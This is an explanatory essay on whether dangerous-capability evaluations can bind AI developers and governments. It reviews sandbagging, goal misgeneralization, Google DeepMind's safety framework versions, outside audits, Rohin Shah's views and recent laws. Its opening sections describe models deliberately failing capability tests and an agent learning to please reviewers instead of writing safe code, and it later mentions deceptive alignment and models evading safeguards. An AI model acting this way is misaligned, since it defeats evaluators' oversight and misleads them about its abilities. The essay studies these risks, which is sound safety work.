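Sandbagging is a more direct threat to the inability argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and a motive to fail a test of that awareness, so a failure could mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. They found no argument in the safety case for ruling out sandbagging, and no attempt to check for it by examining the model's internal workings, though Phuong and her co-authors had acknowledged the problem.

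The objection is less damaging for weak models than for strong ones. A model has to understand a good deal about its situation before it can deliberately fail selected tests, so a model far from that level of understanding probably fails because it lacks the ability. But evaluators need other evidence that the model is far from that level, such as its performance on tasks where it has no reason to hold back. Failures on these tests become less informative as models improve, which is when developers would most like to rely on them.

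Good behaviour in tests may also fail to carry over when the model doesn't know it is being tested. Phuong co-wrote a paper on one cause, *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen even when its developers rewarded the right behaviour throughout training. For example, a coding agent might learn to satisfy its reviewers instead of learning to write safe code. If every reviewer in training and testing is competent, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so evaluators see nothing wrong. With a careless reviewer, the agent could write unsafe code as skilfully as it used to write safe code.

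## How measurements are meant to bind companies and governments

Even a careful test improves safety only if someone acts on the result. Phuong's case assumes that a developer can commit in advance to specific actions based on test results, and that the results can persuade people outside the company. Her talk covered both points briefly, so most of the detail here comes from a paper she co-signed and from policies she described.

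### The plan in the 2023 paper

Shevlane and colleagues want test results to feed into a risk assessment that should "inform (or bind)" the developer's decisions, but they leave open which. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), the blog post announcing the paper, lists four uses of the results for companies and regulators: decisions about training, decisions about deployment, transparency and security.

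If a half-trained model could already break into the imitation hospital network from the earlier example, the developer would, under the plan, pause training and find out where the ability came from. It could then change its training methods or settle for a smaller model. It would warn other developers or a regulator, limit the model's access to networks and tools, and guard against its own staff as well as outside thieves. If it later released the model, it would start with a few users and widen access as evidence of safety built up. Testing would continue after release, because users find new ways to use a model and developers connect it to new tools.

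The developer's own staff would do much of the testing, since they know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers would look for problems the company had missed, and independent auditors would judge whether the model was safe to train further or release. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a mature system could require approval from an auditor or regulator before a risky training run and set a minimum testing period before release. They also advise developers not to promise customers a model by a fixed date. In 2023 they considered the supply of outside auditors underdeveloped.

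Shevlane and colleagues saw that tying decisions to tests creates new problems. A developer that needs a low score to release its model has a reason to train the model to get one, much as Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions tests. They therefore suggest that evaluators keep some tests private. Sharing results could also show competitors that they are falling behind and tempt them to cut safety work. One remedy Shevlane and colleagues suggest is for developers to tell each other only when a model crosses a high danger threshold, and to hold back the details until release.

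### Tests in a proposed law

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed making such tests part of a legal regime. Seven of its 24 authors also co-wrote the extreme-risks paper. Phuong was not one of the 24, so the paper's proposals are not evidence of her views.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. They propose that governments set up a process for writing safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards. Governments could enforce them by giving a supervisory authority the power to penalise developers, or by requiring a licence to release a frontier model and possibly to develop one. Under the proposed minimum standards, a developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities, test how well the developer can control it, and bring in outside experts. The developer would then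 follow a standard procedure for deciding, based on the assessed risk, whether to release the model without restrictions, release it with safeguards or not release it.

A regulator cannot use the tests to decide which models the law covers, because the duties have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues therefore define frontier models as those that *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and suggest the amount of computing used in training as a first way to identify them. They admit their definition is too imprecise for a statute, and warn against both overregulation and delay.

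### What Google DeepMind undertook in 2024

Google DeepMind published its own policy a year later, without waiting for a law. According to Phuong, the company had committed to run evaluations for all seven of its threat models and to apply mitigations when an evaluation triggered them.

Version 1.0 of the framework, which thanks Phuong as a contributor, sets out the seven as critical capability levels:

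- **Autonomy:** a model that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.
- **Biosecurity:** one level for significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another for helping an expert develop a new one.
- **Cybersecurity:** one level for fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and another for enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure.
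- **Machine-learning research:** one level for greatly speeding up AI research, and another for automating it fully at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines a model's size, its training data and improvements in algorithms into one measure. Staff would set the early-warning evaluations so that a model passed them at least one such interval before reaching the critical level. If a model would reach the critical level at 60 units of effective compute, it should pass the evaluations by 10 units.

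The document commits the company to less than Phuong's summary suggests. When a model passes the early-warning evaluations, the company "will formulate a response plan". If the necessary mitigations are not ready, it will either put further deployment or development on hold or add other protocols, such as more precise evaluations, so a worrying result could lead to another test instead of a pause. The company aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, so in July 2024 Phuong was describing a system that was still being built.

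Phuong said scores were rising so steeply that "we need to define clear thresholds for when to take action", but she did not propose any herself.

### How the promises changed

Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide bad aims, according to AGORA's database entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). In version 3.0, from that September, Google DeepMind described explicitly deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest in late September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

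| Subject | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Aim to test at fixed intervals of compute and fine-tuning | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, with an exception for some low-risk releases; again if staff judge that its capabilities have risen enough to matter | Firmer before release, looser afterwards |
| After an alert | Formulate a response plan | Formulate a response plan, which may include moving the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level | Looser |
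| Before release | Have mitigations ready, or pause or add protocols | An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk, with a safety case for any model at a critical level | Firmer |
| Security | Five levels of protection, not yet matched to capabilities | A recommended level of protection for each critical level | Firmer |
| Speeding up AI research | The model *could* significantly speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | The model *has been used* to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Looser |
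| Telling governments | Exploring policies on whom to alert, for example when a model reaches an evaluation threshold | Aim to share information if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Firmer wording, but a higher bar |

The change to the AI-research level matters most for Phuong's argument, because she wanted tests to trigger before a capability became dangerous. Under version 1.0, a model could reach this level before anyone had used it to speed up research, whereas under version 3.1 it does so only after AI progress has sped up. The company still sets an alert threshold below the level, but outsiders no longer have a figure such as "tripling" to check its judgement against.

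Google DeepMind also lets its staff consider competitors' models. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It applies similar reasoning to security. This reasoning can be correct for one release, since withholding a model does little good when criminals can use an equivalent. Over several releases, though, each company can cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

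The company responds to this problem by saying that its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. It says this to explain the limits of acting alone, but this is also a good argument for rules that cover every developer.

### Who checks the company

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management, compared the policies of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They supported each score with quotations and reasons.

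They looked for policies that pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. To use invented numbers, a company might state that once a model solves half of a set of hard cyber challenges, its safeguards must block 99% of attempts to misuse it. The policy should also state the probability and severity of harm the company will accept, and commit the company to pause if it can't provide the required protection.

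No company came close to meeting the full standard. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer. Three other companies, not including Google DeepMind, mentioned something similar. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on each criterion would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall can't be blamed on the field being new.

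The scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scores also predate version 3.1. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a policy says a company will act "as appropriate", outsiders can't predict its decision or show afterwards that it broke its commitment, even if the company behaves well. They also warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

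A member of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, reviewed the newer version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed the earlier warning levels and stronger security but found the new governance section thin, because it does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian-language news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, wrote in August that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move in September from DeepMind to Google's public policy and government relations unit. The move could make the assessors more independent of the people building the models, but it could also expose them to pressure from a unit whose job is to represent the company's interests to governments.

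### A colleague's case against rules written in advance

In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah explained why he rejects much of the idea that companies should bind themselves. Shah heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.)

His main reason is that research changes which actions are best. Two or three years earlier, he said, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so that the models could help with safety research. Many would now remove such writing, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI or to evade the safeguards it describes. A company that had committed to adding the writing would now have to follow a bad policy.

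Shah also thinks such promises don't hold. Anthropic used the word "commit" repeatedly in the first version of its safety policy and later removed much of that language, which Shah thought was right. One critic of Google's first framework titled a forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, and Shah recalled people objecting that the framework never used the word "commit". He considers that caution a reason to trust Google more, since it promises only what it expects to do. The word's absence also means that Phuong's "we have committed" was stronger than the text she was describing.

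The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people outside a company may have no reason to trust its staff to do the right thing when the time comes. Shah answered that well-informed outsiders should be able to examine what companies actually do. He favours third-party evaluators with substantial access, detailed public scorecards, and oversight similar to central banks' supervision of commercial banks.

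Shah is right that a company can rewrite its own policy, but a written rule is useful even after the company abandons it. Because version 1.0 gave a number for the AI-research level, readers can see that the number was later removed. Shah's alternative also depends on access, which a company can refuse unless it has firmly promised it or a law requires it. He was more sympathetic to promises of access than to others, though he worried that outside evaluators might not protect information about weapons as well as Google does.

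Who decides matters just as much for Phuong's third premise. Shah described his team's role as advisory. It can recommend against a launch and take its concerns up the management chain, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it, so a test result binds the company only if its leaders choose to act on it.

Shah also doubts the value of requiring capability tests before every release. Companies want to launch quickly, so the requirement pressures evaluators to build tests that run fast. The minimum testing period that Shevlane and colleagues suggested would relieve some of that pressure. Shah thinks testing the previous model is usually enough, provided the alert threshold leaves a wide enough margin, because capabilities improve fairly smoothly. He makes an exception for tests of what a model tends to do, since small changes in training can greatly alter its behaviour.

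This is close to Phuong's idea of an early-warning evaluation. The disagreement is mainly about whether the test must come before each release. Google DeepMind's current policy on a new frontier model's first general release is stricter than Shah's argument would require.

### When a capability changed a release

In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This sequence was much like the one Shevlane and colleagues had proposed.

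Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the model improved the ability to find flaws in practice. An attacker has to know of a flaw before exploiting it, so the danger to ordinary software was harder to judge than the restriction suggested.

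The jump is also a problem for Shah's reliance on smooth progress. In the earlier example, scores rose by 4 points a month and the company kept a 24-point gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. Seven months of extra progress would add 28 points at once, so a model that tested just below the alert threshold could have a successor above the critical level, with no warning in between. A developer that relies on its last round of tests needs a margin large enough to cover such a jump.

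Google made a similar decision that autumn. According to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts for the time being, to avoid misuse by hackers. Both cases show that companies will delay a general release because of what a model can do. They are weaker evidence for Phuong's third premise, because a company can make such a decision without a rule requiring it.

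### Persuading people outside the company

Phuong's fourth premise has some support from inside Google DeepMind. Shah said the company used to survey its researchers about what had changed their minds on AI safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. Seeing what a model can do evidently persuades technical people, but these researchers could use the models themselves. A politician reading a score on a hacking test may be much harder to persuade.

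Shevlane and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and recommended demonstrations for policymakers and the public, such as videos or interactive displays, with the test results as supporting evidence. When an audience member asked Phuong how people could agree on what is dangerous, she gave similar examples, mentioning OpenAI's study of biological attack planning and her colleagues' demonstrations of an agent that sometimes did something other than what it was told.

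She added that wider access to knowledge is usually good, but perhaps not when it helps undergraduates build bioweapons. She still thought agreement would take a broader conversation, which the lab need not lead. Google DeepMind (2025) took a similar position in its post on version 2.0, writing that choosing the right thresholds would require "the input of broader society, including governments".

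Her answer separates disagreements about what a model can do from disagreements about how much risk its benefits justify. A good experiment can settle whether a model helps undergraduates make a pathogen. But suppose the experiment shows that the model doubles a very small chance of success and also helps thousands of students learn biology. People who accept both findings can still disagree about whether to release the model. Companies' policies give little guidance on this second kind of disagreement, as the low scores for defining acceptable risk show.

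### What the law now requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model fail. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

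California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Phuong did not discuss SB 53 in her talk or endorse any particular regulation.

The Californian law makes a company's own promises enforceable, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company takes a much greater legal risk by promising to halt development when a model passes a named test than by promising to respond "as appropriate". The law could encourage vaguer frameworks unless regulators also specify what a framework must contain, as the European code does.
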